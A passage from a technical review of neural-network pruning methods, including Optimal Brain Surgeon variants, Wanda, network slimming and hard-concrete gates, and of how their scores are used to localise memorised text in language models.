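| Frantar and Alistarh | Change in layer output | Between inputs to the same output | 17 million |
| Sun and colleagues | Change in layer output | None | 4,096 |
| *The LLM Surgeon* | The model's loss | Between all weights in the matrix, approximately | 34 million |

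Scores based on the model's loss are in the same units in every layer, so *The LLM Surgeon* can rank rows and columns from different layers together and prune sensitive layers less. It removed 20–30% of Llama 2 7B by deleting whole rows and columns, with little drop in performance. SparseGPT and Wanda usually prune every layer by the same fraction, because an error in one layer's output may matter more than an error of the same size in another's.

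### Pruning in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work still modifies SparseGPT or Wanda. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to Wanda's score, computed within one region of the model at a time. *MOONSHOT* (2026) describes two current approaches to pruning without retraining, one based on layer-wise reconstruction and the other on the empirical Fisher matrix. It names OSSCAR as the state of the art for removing whole structures. *CORP* (2026) argues that estimating and inverting large curvature matrices takes too much computation and memory for large transformers, and it selects structures by their activations instead.

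For localisation, the more useful development is calibrating on data from a specific task. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute Wanda scores once on general text and once on task examples. They sort each layer's inputs into those more active on general text, those more active on the task, and those about equally active on both. Weights on inputs in the first two groups keep the score from the data on which those inputs are more active, while weights on inputs in the third group get the sum of both scores. The method protects weights that the task uses, but it also favours generally useful weights.

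*ConceptPrune* (2024) removes the weights with the highest Wanda scores, rather than the lowest, to stop an image generator from producing a concept. It computes the scores on prompts for that concept.

### From weights to neurons

Removing a neuron means deleting its whole output vector vᵢ, so the block formula ½ bᵀM⁻¹b applies, with vᵢ as b. Kurtic and colleagues used the same formula to prune groups of four weights. For a neuron with 4,096 output weights, M has about 17 million entries.

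Kronecker factors make the formula manageable. In the second feed-forward matrix, vᵢ is a column and the inputs are the neurons' activations, so *The LLM Surgeon*'s cost for a column is a score for a neuron:

½ vᵢᵀGvᵢ/[A⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The numerator measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the direction of vᵢ. Dividing by [A⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the same as multiplying by the part of the neuron's average squared activation that the layer's other neurons can't predict. If two neurons always fire in proportion to each other, both score zero, because changing either neuron's output vector could make up for removing the other.

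Summing Wanda's squared weight scores over vᵢ gives a score for the whole neuron. This score equals ‖vᵢ‖² times the neuron's summed squared activation, which is the squared size of the removed term hᵢvᵢ summed over the calibration tokens. It takes very little compute, but a neuron with a large, nearly constant activation will score high on any text. Yavuz's capital-city neurons had activations like this.

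### The first-order term

A simpler way to score a neuron with all weights frozen is to put a gate mᵢ on it, so that it contributes mᵢhᵢvᵢ to the layer's output. The gate starts at 1, and closing it changes mᵢ by −1. A Taylor expansion of the loss ℓ then gives

rise in loss ≈ −∂ℓ/∂mᵢ + ½ ∂²ℓ/∂mᵢ²

The first term equals −hᵢ∂ℓ/∂hᵢ, summed over tokens. This is the quick gradient estimate of a neuron's effect, and it is positive when the neuron lowers the loss. The second term equals ½ vᵢᵀH_v vᵢ, where H_v is the part of the Hessian for vᵢ. This is the saliency of the output vector without compensation, because closing the gate scales all the weights in vᵢ to zero together.

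Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky introduced this first-order score in *Skeletonization* (1989). They gave each unit in a small network a coefficient like mᵢ and estimated its relevance from the slope of the error at mᵢ = 1. They noticed that the slope of a squared error vanishes as the network fits its data, so they used the absolute error instead. Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues revived the idea for image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). Their method, which became known as Taylor pruning, scores a unit by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient. Near a minimum, the signed values average out to about zero, but their absolute values still differ between units.

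The first-order term can't be dropped when scoring neurons on one chosen text or task, because training brings only the average slope over the corpus close to zero. Suppose closing a neuron's gate would raise the loss on legal text by 0.3 to first order and lower it on poetry by the same amount. If the corpus is half legal text and half poetry, the average slope is zero. But for a researcher studying which neurons matter for legal text, the first-order term is 0.3 and may be larger than the rest of the expansion.

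Tian and colleagues drop the first-order term on the grounds that the model is near convergence, even though their loss includes task data on which it may not have converged. *Wanda++* cites earlier work in which adding gradients improved Wanda's score, evidence that the term matters even for general compression. SparseGPT and Wanda can leave it out because they measure changes in a layer's output, and the slope of that loss is zero at the original weights whatever text they use. However, this means they don't measure changes in the behaviour itself.

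Even with both terms, the estimate is unreliable when the model is very confident. Suppose two tokens in a passage each have one plausible alternative, and the model gives the first token a probability of 99.9% and the second 73%. Their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability and the alternative's, are 7 and 1. Neuron A adds 8 to the first token's log-odds, so removing it lowers them to −1, a probability of 27%. Neuron B adds only 0.2 to the second token's log-odds.

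| Neuron | First-order term | Second-order term | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.036 | **1.312** |
| B | 0.054 | 0.004 | **0.058** | 0.058 |

The estimate ranks B above A, although removing A does more than twenty times as much damage. Models make many confident predictions like the first one on memorised text.

### Second Order Unlearning

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) adapted second-order pruning to delete memorised text. Their method, Second Order Unlearning, computes the gradient of the loss on each of a set of memorised sequences. It uses these gradients to build the inverse empirical Fisher matrix of each layer in blocks, following Kurtic and colleagues. It then gives every weight the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, with the approximate Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian,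 and sets the K highest-scoring weights in the whole model to zero. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues tried values of K between 0.001% and 10% of the weights.

Second Order Unlearning takes only the score from Optimal Brain Surgeon. It doesn't adjust the remaining weights, and it deletes all K weights at once instead of recomputing the scores after each deletion. Leaving out the adjustment makes sense when the aim is to destroy the recitation, since adjusting the other weights would restore it. But the score still estimates the damage that would remain after adjustment, so the method would rank a weight like weight 1 in the four-weight example low and probably leave it in place. For a single weight, the diagonal score ½Fᵢᵢwᵢ² would better match deletion without adjustment.

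The empirical Fisher matrix also works poorly on text that a model recites with confidence. For a choice between two tokens, the true curvature of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right token. The empirical Fisher matrix instead contains (1 − p)², which is about a thousand times too small at p = 0.999. If the gradients are small enough, the constant added to make the matrix invertible outweighs them, and the scores again rank weights almost entirely by magnitude.

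The method also has no term for other text, so weights that the model needs for everything can rank as high as those specific to the memorised sequences. In the same study, it damaged other abilities more than the best mask-based method did. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that the approximate Hessian probably hurt the method's performance. They also say the method's memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules out models with billions of them. With blocks of fixed size, memory use grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but blocks of 50 weights would still require storing 140 billion numbers for a model with 2.8 billion weights.

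### What survives pruning

If low-scoring weights are unimportant, removing them should leave a model's internal workings mostly intact. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in two image classifiers in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* They broke each prediction into interactions, sets of image patches that jointly affect the result. Light pruning mainly removed interactions among four or more patches, and accuracy hardly changed. About half of these interactions favoured the right answer and half opposed it. Accuracy dropped once pruning began to remove simpler interactions. A small change in average loss can therefore accompany large changes in how a network handles particular inputs, though these experiments don't show whether language models behave the same way.

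In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of three language models before and after pruning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) had already applied them to compressed models. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature from the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better).

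| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 2,583 | 53 |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in all three models. Borobia and colleagues say that it also preserved performance better throughout, but in their results for Gemma 3 it did worse than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. The unpruned Gemma 2 had a perplexity of 410, which they call anomalously high and attribute to the short contexts in their test.

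Rare features survived much more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the features in the least active fifth survived, compared with 14.6% in the most active fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the least active fifth to the most active. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones depend on more separate weights.

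The high survival rates may have a simpler explanation. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. The much higher survival rates came from comparisons that used one starting point, seed 0, as the reference. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models both started from seed 0, that could explain many of the matches. The effect would be largest for rare features, which are active on fewer training examples and may move less from their initial directions. Training the autoencoders for the original and pruned models from different seeds would test this.

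Another check avoided this problem by using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the unpruned models. On the original Gemma 3, such an autoencoder failed to reconstruct 1.1% of the variance in the activations. Removing half the weights raised this to 2.4% with Wanda and 7.7% with magnitude pruning, so Wanda again changed the activations less.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model. They took the 100 features with the best matches after pruning and the 100 with the worst, removed each one, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the first group and 0.696 for the second, and the groups differed by no more than 1.2% in any model. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance. But each test also replaced the model's activations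 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which in Gemma 3 missed 37% of the variance. That error was present whichever feature they removed, and could account for most of the measured change in both groups. Comparing each result with the reconstruction with no features removed would isolate each feature's effect.

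## Network slimming and learned neuron scales

Network slimming scores each unit by a scale that multiplies its output. It learns this scale through further training instead of calculating a score from the slopes and curvatures of the loss. An L1 penalty pushes the scales toward zero during training, so a scale stays large only if shrinking it would make the predictions noticeably worse.

### Scales in image networks

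*Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to remove whole channels from image classifiers. A channel is the output of one filter applied across the image, and it corresponds roughly to a neuron in a feed-forward layer. Deleting a channel deletes every weight into or out of it, and ordinary training rarely leaves all those weights close to zero. The method avoids this problem by penalising a single number that multiplies the whole channel.

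Most image networks already had such a number. Batch normalisation subtracts from each channel z its mean μ over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ(z − μ)/s + β

Liu and colleagues used γ as the channel's gate. They trained the weights W and all the scales together to minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x, W), y) + λ Σ |γ|

The first sum is the usual loss on images x with labels y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty pushes small scales toward zero as hard as large ones, so it can reduce them all the way to zero. With a penalty on γ², the push would weaken as the scale shrank. After training, Liu and colleagues ranked the scales across the whole network, deleted the channels below a chosen percentile, and fine-tuned the remaining network.

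On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, network slimming removed 70% of the channels of the network VGGNet. Its parameters fell from 20.0 million to 2.3 million, and its test error fell from 6.34% to 6.20%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, removing half the channels of a related network cut its parameters by 82.5% without reducing accuracy.

When a channel's scale γ is 0, the channel still outputs β, its average value before the next non-linear function. Shrinking γ to 0 during training is therefore close to mean ablation, whereas pruning removes the whole channel, including β. Fine-tuning can correct for this difference in a compressed network, but it would matter to anyone using γ to interpret the original one.

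Liu and colleagues warn that scales added to a network without batch normalisation are not meaningful as importance scores. Halving a scale and doubling the weights that feed the channel lowers the penalty and leaves the output unchanged. Batch normalisation prevents this because it cancels any rescaling of z. But if the next non-linear function only sets negative values to zero, halving γ and β and doubling the weights that read the channel also leaves the output unchanged. The training penalised large weights, which discourages this but does not rule it out.

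*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) also penalises the batch-normalisation scales. It prunes only layers that have these scales, to avoid problems it identifies with penalising large blocks of weights.

### Scales in BERT

Transformers normalise their vectors differently and have no ready-made scale for each head or feed-forward neuron. *EarlyBERT* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a scale to every attention head and feed-forward neuron in BERT, and trained the scales and weights together under an L1 penalty.

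They wanted to train the network with less computation. When fine-tuning BERT for a task, they ran this search for only a fifth of one pass through the data. They then deleted the units with the smallest scales, reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and trained the smaller network. In the 12-layer version of BERT, they removed 4 of the 12 heads in each layer and 40% of all neurons. They compared heads only within a layer, because ranking them across layers could remove every head in one layer and make the network impossible to train.

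Averaged over four language tasks, accuracy was 88.9% for the full model, 87.9% for the model pruned by the scales and 85.9% for one pruned at random. Pruning by the scales reduced training time by 40–45%. The scales clearly carried some information about which neurons mattered, but random pruning lowered accuracy by only about three points because retraining recovered most of the loss.

This design also has the problem that Liu and colleagues described. A neuron with scale c contributes c·hᵢvᵢ to its layer's output, so training can shrink c and enlarge vᵢ to compensate. A search this short leaves little time for that, but the objective does not prevent it.

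### Learning the scales for one passage

The version that Chang and colleagues built for memorised text, which they call SLIMMING, freezes the weights and so removes this problem. It learns one scale mᵢ for each feed-forward neuron by minimising

ℓ(m) + λ Σ |mᵢ|

Here ℓ is the loss on the passage's continuation, given its opening. For the Pythia models, the opening was 32 tokens and the continuation was 48. Every scale starts at 1, which reproduces the original model, and training keeps it between 0 and 1. Each neuron has the same scale at every token.

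For one passage in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this took about 12 seconds on a single graphics card. Removing the model's 524,288 feed-forward neurons one at a time took 8.5 hours.

The method can compensate for closing one neuron by closing another that works against it, but it can't amplify other neurons, because no scale can exceed 1. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the log-odds of the right word and another subtracts 3. If they affect nothing else, closing both lowers the penalty without changing the prediction. Both then score zero, although removing only the first would do a lot of damage. SLIMMING therefore measures something between the damage from plain removal and the damage left after Optimal Brain Surgeon has adjusted the other weights.

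A scale multiplies a neuron's whole activation, including any part that is the same on all text. Yavuz's capital-city neurons could keep high scales for this reason, because their activations are large and nearly constant. The loss also gives equal weight to every token in the continuation, including tokens a model could predict without memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared each token's log-probability under a target model and under a reference model that had seen less of the text. Across twelve model and dataset combinations, the 10% of positions where the target model's advantage was greatest accounted for 30–89% of its total advantage, counting only positions where it had one. A neuron that supports ordinary grammar at the other positions can still get a high scale.

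Chang and colleagues select the top neurons separately in each layer. All the localisation methods they tested gave larger scores to neurons in the lower layers, so a single ranking would select hardly any from the upper layers. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ranked units across layers and found that later layers lost more units. A neuron's scale may therefore partly reflect its depth, so comparisons between layers need caution.

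### What the scale measures

A single neuron shows how the penalty turns damage into a score. Suppose that the loss is at a minimum when the neuron's gate is fully open and has curvature a along the gate. Setting the gate to m raises the loss by ½a(1 − m)², so removing the neuron completely raises it by ½a. SLIMMING minimises

½a(1 − m)² + λm

The slope of this expression is −a(1 − m) + λ, which is zero when 1 − m = λ/a. If λ is larger than a, the slope is positive over the whole range and the best value is 0. The learned scale is therefore

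m = max(0, 1 − λ/a)

With λ = 0.3, three neurons that don't interact get the following scales.

| Neuron | Curvature a | Rise in loss if removed | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The scales put the neurons in the right order, but they are not proportional to the damage. Removing a fourth neuron with a curvature of 20 would do ten times as much damage as removing neuron 1, but its scale would be only 0.985. Every neuron with a curvature below 0.3 gets a scale of exactly 0, so the scales can't rank those neurons.

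The penalty also shrinks the scales of the remaining neurons. Opening neuron 2's gate from 0.625 to 1 would lower the loss by 0.056 but raise the penalty by 0.113. In this model no neuron's scale reaches 1, however important the neuron is. Chang and colleagues found that SLIMMING tends to leave most scales between 0 and 1. But they test the scores with each neuron either fully present or absent, so the tested network differs from the one in which the scales were learned. This doesn't change the order of the three neurons above. In a real model, though, a neuron's effect depends on the others, so a scale learned while thousands of gates were partly closed may be a poor guide to the neuron's effect when some gates are shut and the rest fully open. Hard-concrete gates address this because most of them are fully open or fully shut during training.

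Shrinkage also makes it hard to decide where to cut. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron-level Structured Pruning using Polarization Regularizer*, trained an image classifier with network slimming and found many scales crowded around the pruning threshold, with no gap between the units kept and those removed. They replaced the L1 penalty with

Σ (t|γᵢ| − |γᵢ − γ̄|)

where γ̄ is the average scale and t is a constant. The second term rewards scales for being far from the average. With scales limited to the range from 0 to 1, this penalty on its own is lowest when a fraction ½ − t/4 of them are at 1 and the rest are at 0, for t between −2 and 2. On ImageNet, a network with 76.15% accuracy fell to 74.88% with network slimming and to 75.63% with the new penalty, for about the same saving in computation.

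That helps compression, but the gap is harder to interpret for localisation because the penalty creates two groups whether or not the neurons' importance divides that way. The researcher's choice of t also influences the size of each group.

### Neurons that do the same job

The L1 penalty depends only on the sum of the scales, so it stays the same however that sum is split between two identical neurons. Suppose each neuron contributes one unit to a total of two, and the loss rises by ½ × 0.3 × (2 − m₁ − m₂)². With λ = 0.3, the loss plus the penalty is smallest when the two scales sum to 1. Scales of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, or 1 and 0 all give the same loss and the same penalty.

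If both scales start at 1, plain gradient descent lowers them equally and each neuron ends at 0.5. A single neuron that did the work of both would have a scale of 0.75. The method therefore scores a mechanism lower when it is spread over several neurons than when it is in one, and a ranking may put both duplicates below neurons that matter less than the pair does.

A small difference between two neurons can produce a large difference in their scales. If the first neuron contributes 1.1 units instead of 1, and the loss measures the shortfall from the new total of 2.1, the best scales are 1 and 0. The first neuron then looks essential and the second useless, although the first is only 10% stronger. A researcher who wants to find every neuron involved in reciting a passage would need to repeat the search with the first neuron removed, or test the two together.

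### The strength of the penalty and the length of training

In the formula for a single neuron, changing λ creates or removes ties but never reverses the order. With λ = 1, for example, neurons 2 and 3 would both score 0. The order can reverse when the loss isn't quadratic, as with neurons A and B, which the Taylor estimate ranked the wrong way round. Removing A, which supports a token predicted with 99.9% probability, does far more damage than removing B, which slightly supports a less certain one. Minimising the sum of the two tokens' losses plus the penalty gives these scales:

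| λ | Scale of A | Scale of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | **1.00** |
| 0.3 | **0.53** | 0 |

With the stronger penalty, A's scale falls until the probability of its token has dropped to about 96%, where the loss is steep enough to balance the penalty. B's effect on the loss is too weak to balance the penalty at any scale, so its scale falls to zero. The learned scales therefore rank A first. The Taylor estimate could not do this because it used only the slope and curvature at full scale, where the loss for A is almost flat. With the weaker penalty, the scales stay close to that flat region and B ranks first again.

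Stopping too early can cause the same error. With λ = 0.3 and plain gradient descent in small steps, A's scale falls faster than B's at first because reducing it barely raises the loss. B ranks higher until both scales have fallen to about 0.62. A's scale then levels off while B's continues towards zero.

The experiments on BERT give limited evidence about how much these choices matter. When Chen and colleagues raised λ a hundredfold, average accuracy after retraining fell only from 88.55% to 88.42%. But retraining can hide differences in which units were chosen. They also compared the masks produced by stopping the search at different times. The masks settled early, although in pretraining those for the feed-forward neurons later began to diverge again. They recommend stopping before that happens. On one task, accuracy rose abruptly once the search had covered 20% of the first pass through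 the data, and only slightly after that.

Without retraining, nothing makes up for a poor choice of neurons. Chang and colleagues report that SLIMMING is sensitive to settings such as λ, the learning rate and the number of training epochs. They tuned these for each model on five memorised passages, then used the same values for all the others. Sakarvadia and colleagues also tuned the settings when they applied the method to Pythia models. A value of λ that suits the five tuning passages may be too weak for a passage the model recites more confidently, and the scales could then remain in the flat region of the loss.

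## Hard-concrete gates

The L1 penalty in network slimming lowers every neuron's scale, including those of the neurons it keeps. An L0 penalty avoids this because it counts the nonzero gates, so a gate at 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as a gate at 1. However, counting makes training difficult. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solves this by making the gates random.

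### Why a count gives no gradient

With one gate zᵢ on each neuron, the aim is to minimise

ℓ(z) + λ × (number of gates that are not 0)

The number of nonzero gates stays the same as a gate moves from 1 to 0.5 to 0.01, and drops by one only when the gate reaches exactly 0. The slope of this count is zero everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent no information about which gates to close. Trying every mask is also impossible, because a model with 524,288 feed-forward neurons has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ masks, a number with about 158,000 digits.

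Suppose instead that each gate is a coin flip that comes up open with probability πᵢ. The average number of open gates is then the sum of the πᵢ, which changes smoothly. The average loss also changes smoothly, but computing it exactly means averaging over every mask. The general method REINFORCE can estimate its gradient from a few random masks, but Louizos and colleagues reject it because the estimates vary too much from sample to sample. Another option is the concrete distribution, which replaces the coin flip with a random number between 0 and 1 that tends to fall near one end. Gradients can pass through this number, but it never equals 0, so the gate never removes a neuron completely.

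The hard-concrete distribution adds exact zeros and ones. Each gate has one learned parameter, log α, and every training step produces a value for the gate as follows:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1−u) + log α)/β).
3. Stretch s to the interval from γ to ζ: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is below 0 and ζ is above 1.
4. Clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and γ is the lower end of the interval that s is stretched to, not a scale. Raising log α makes the gate more likely to be open. The constant β, called the temperature, controls how strongly s clusters near 0 and 1. Stretching moves some values below 0 or above 1, and clipping sets those values to exactly 0 or 1.

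Because the random number u doesn't depend on log α, the gate is a deterministic function of log α for any given u, and training can follow its slope. When clipping sets the gate to exactly 0 or 1, that slope is zero, so the draw gives no information about how to change log α. The loss averaged over many draws still changes smoothly with log α.

The penalty needs the probability that a gate is not zero. *DPMA* (2026), a method for compressing language models in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward blocks, derives it in a few steps. The gate is above 0 when s is greater than −γ/(ζ − γ). Undoing the sigmoid turns this into the condition

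log u − log(1−u) > β log(−γ/ζ) − log α

The left side exceeds any number c with probability σ(−c). The expected number of open gates is therefore

Σ σ(log αᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ))

This sum has a slope with respect to every log αᵢ, so it can replace the count. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and fix each gate at

ẑ = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

### A worked gate

The usual constants are β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With log α = 0, four draws of u give these values:

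| u | s | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

This gate is exactly 0 when u is below 0.168 and exactly 1 when u is above 0.832, so it is fully shut in 17% of draws, fully open in 17%, and in between in the other 66%. The formula also gives a probability of 0.83 that the gate is not zero, since β log(−γ/ζ) = −1.60 and σ(1.60) = 0.83. The test-time gate is 0.5.

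A hard-concrete gate is exactly 0 or 1 more often as log α moves away from zero, so it is nearly binary only at some settings. At log α = 3, the gate is exactly 1 in 80% of draws and exactly 0 in 1%.

The constants strongly affect how often a gate is exactly 0 or 1. *BFHD* (2026), a model of clinical test results, uses a temperature of 1/8 and an interval from −1 to 2. With these values, a gate with log α = 0 would be exactly 0 or 1 in 96% of draws. This would make the network in training much closer to the one used at test time, but such a gate would get a gradient from the loss in only 4% of draws.

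### The three neurons again

The last section used three neurons that don't interact, with curvatures aᵢ of 2, 0.8 and 0.2. Removing neuron i raises the loss by ½aᵢ. Under an exact L0 penalty with λ = 0.3, a fully open gate adds 0.3 to the objective (loss plus penalty), and a shut gate adds ½aᵢ. A partly open gate adds 0.3 plus some loss, so it is always worse than a fully open one. Minimizing the objective therefore keeps a neuron at full strength if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ, and otherwise drops it.

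| Neuron | Rise in loss if removed | Scale under L1 | Gate under exact L0 | Starting values of log α that lead to an open gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1 | All |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1 | Above about −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Above about 1.8 |

So λ is the smallest amount of damage that justifies keeping a neuron. But the exact gates don't rank the neurons they keep. Neurons 1 and 2 both get a gate of 1, although removing neuron 1 does two and a half times as much damage.

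The last column shows where hard-concrete gates can depart from the exact penalty. It uses the usual constants and gradient descent on the loss averaged over the noise. Starting from log α = 0, the gates reach the exact solution. Starting from 2.2, neuron 3's gate opens further and never closes. At 2.2, the gate is exactly 0 in only 2% of draws but partly closed in a third. Lowering log α a little mostly produces more partly closed draws, which raise the loss without reducing the count. When neuron 2's gate starts low, it closes further and never opens, because partly open draws incur the full penalty but recover only part of the loss.

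Random gates do better on neurons A and B, which the Taylor estimate ranked in the wrong order. Removing A raises the loss by 1.312 and removing B raises it by 0.058, so no exact L0 penalty would drop A and keep B. The hard-concrete version also ranks them correctly if both gates start at log α = 2. With λ = 0.3, A's gate opens and B's closes. With λ = 0.01, where slimming ranked B above A, both gates open but A's log α rises faster. Some of the random draws nearly or completely remove A, so its gradient reflects the resulting increase in loss.

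An L0 penalty can determine how many duplicate neurons to keep, which an L1 penalty leaves open. In the earlier example, two neurons each contribute one unit to a total of two. With λ = 0.3, keeping both gives a penalty of 0.6, keeping neither gives a loss of 0.6, and keeping one gives a combined penalty and loss of 0.45. The best mask therefore keeps one neuron, and repeating the search with different random seeds can show whether the choice between the two was arbitrary.

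### Scoring neurons in a frozen model

Chang and colleagues adapted the method to memorised text under the name HARD CONCRETE. As in SLIMMING, they freeze all the model's weights and put one gate on each feed-forward neuron. Each gate has a learned parameter mᵢ, which takes the place of α. For one passage, they minimise

ℓ(m) + λ Σ σ(log mᵢ − C), with C = β log(−γ/ζ)

where ℓ is the loss on the passage's continuation, computed with randomly drawn gates, and the sum is the expected number of open gates. They use the same γ and ζ as Louizos and colleagues. The neuron's importance score is

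σ(log mᵢ)

This score is the test-time gate before stretching and clipping. The unclipped score still ranks neurons with log m above 2.4, all of which would score exactly 1 after clipping. Scoring all the neurons for one passage in the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about a minute, five times as long as SLIMMING.

The order among open gates matters because the method then selects a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer. If 3% of a layer's gates are open and the test removes 0.5% of its neurons, the selection depends entirely on the ranking of the open gates, about which an exact L0 penalty gives no information.

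The order of the scores depends on how the gates move during training. In the three-neuron example, no gate settles at an intermediate value. The parameters keep drifting towards fully open or fully shut, and the score reflects how far each one has moved when training stops. If two gates start at the same value, plain gradient descent moves the gate of the neuron whose removal does more damage further towards open, so the order is correct. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps separately can weaken this link between damage and score, because they partly even out how fast different parameters move.

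Because the gates are drawn at random, HARD CONCRETE measures a neuron's value while many others are missing or weakened. If all 524,288 gates started at log m = 0, a typical draw would shut about 88,000 neurons and partly close another 348,000, which would probably prevent the model from reciting anything. Starting them at 2.2 would still shut about 11,500. This helps the method find neurons that back each other up, since the model needs one when a draw removes the other. But a neuron's high score may not match the effect of removing it from the intact model.

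### What the researcher has to choose

HARD CONCRETE is as sensitive to its settings as SLIMMING is, and it has more settings. Chang and colleagues also had to tune the temperature and the gates' starting value.

**Penalty or target.** A researcher can fix λ and accept however many gates stay open, or fix the share of gates to close. Compression usually needs the second option, as *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on removing whole structures, points out. The usual technique replaces the penalty with a term such as

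λ₁(s − t) + λ₂(s − t)²

where s is the expected share of closed gates and t is the target. Training adjusts the gates to lower the total objective and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, known as Lagrange multipliers, to raise it. While too few gates are closed, the pressure to close more keeps growing. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which prunes models that read long texts, raises the target gradually from 0, usually over more than half of training.

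A fixed sparsity target makes behaviours easier to compare but hides differences in how many neurons they need. With a target of 99%, the search should return about 1% of neurons whether a behaviour depends on ten neurons or ten thousand. A fixed λ lets the number of neurons vary, but because λ is measured in units of loss, the result depends on how the loss is averaged. If removing a neuron adds 4.8 to the loss on just one token of a 48-token passage, the average loss rises by only 0.1, and the search would drop the neuron at λ = 0.3.

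The penalty can also affect which layers appear important. Louizos and colleagues gated the 784 inputs and the hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons in a digit classifier, and weighted each gate's penalty by the number of weights it controlled. One λ for the whole network left 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100 neurons, with an error of 1.4%. A separate λ for each layer left 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 neurons, with an error of 1.8%, removing about two-thirds of the last hidden layer that the single λ had left intact.

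**Starting values and learning rate.** *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which uses the gates to choose between mathematical formulas, describes the starting value as a prior, which the researcher can set lower for units that should stay closed unless there is strong evidence for them. For localisation, equal starting values are easier to defend, since otherwise the ranking partly reproduces the researcher's expectations. In *BFHD*, the gates had a higher learning rate than the weights, because a shared rate made the gates unstable or damaged the predictions. If the weights are frozen, only the gates need a learning rate, but a step that is too large can close a gate before the neuron's effect on the loss is clear.

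**Length of training.** *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* suggests stopping once most gates have less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance of being non-zero. With the usual constants, a gate passes 99% at log α = 3.0 but doesn't fall below 1% until log α = −6.2. Gates therefore take longer to count as closed than as open. The rule works well for choosing a mask but doesn't ensure that the order of the gates has stopped changing.

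Turning learned gates into a set of neurons requires a cut-off. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) compares continuous gates with the sets obtained by keeping every gate above 0.5. Of 5,376 such sets, 316 were empty. In these cases, the total gate strength could be spread over many gates below the cut-off, so the continuous gates still supported measurable behaviour. An empty set therefore doesn't mean that no units matter, and researchers should report how the behaviour changes when the gates become binary.

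### Straight-through binary masks

A simpler design keeps every gate at exactly 0 or 1 throughout training. Each gate has a learned number and is open when that number is above zero. The step from shut to open has no useful gradient, so the straight-through estimator skips it during backpropagation and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate as the gradient for the learned number. This helps with localisation because training uses the same kind of binary mask as the later ablation test.

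Louizos and colleagues object that ignoring the step biases the gradient. This bias can be serious. For neuron A, the slope of the loss with respect to the gate has magnitude 0.007 when the gate is open and 5.85 when it is shut. With λ = 0.3, the penalty outweighs the slope at the open gate, so the estimator closes it, then strongly reopens it. Under plain gradient descent, the gate keeps switching and is open about 95% of the time, so whether A is in the final mask depends on when training stops. Averaging the gate over the last training steps would help.

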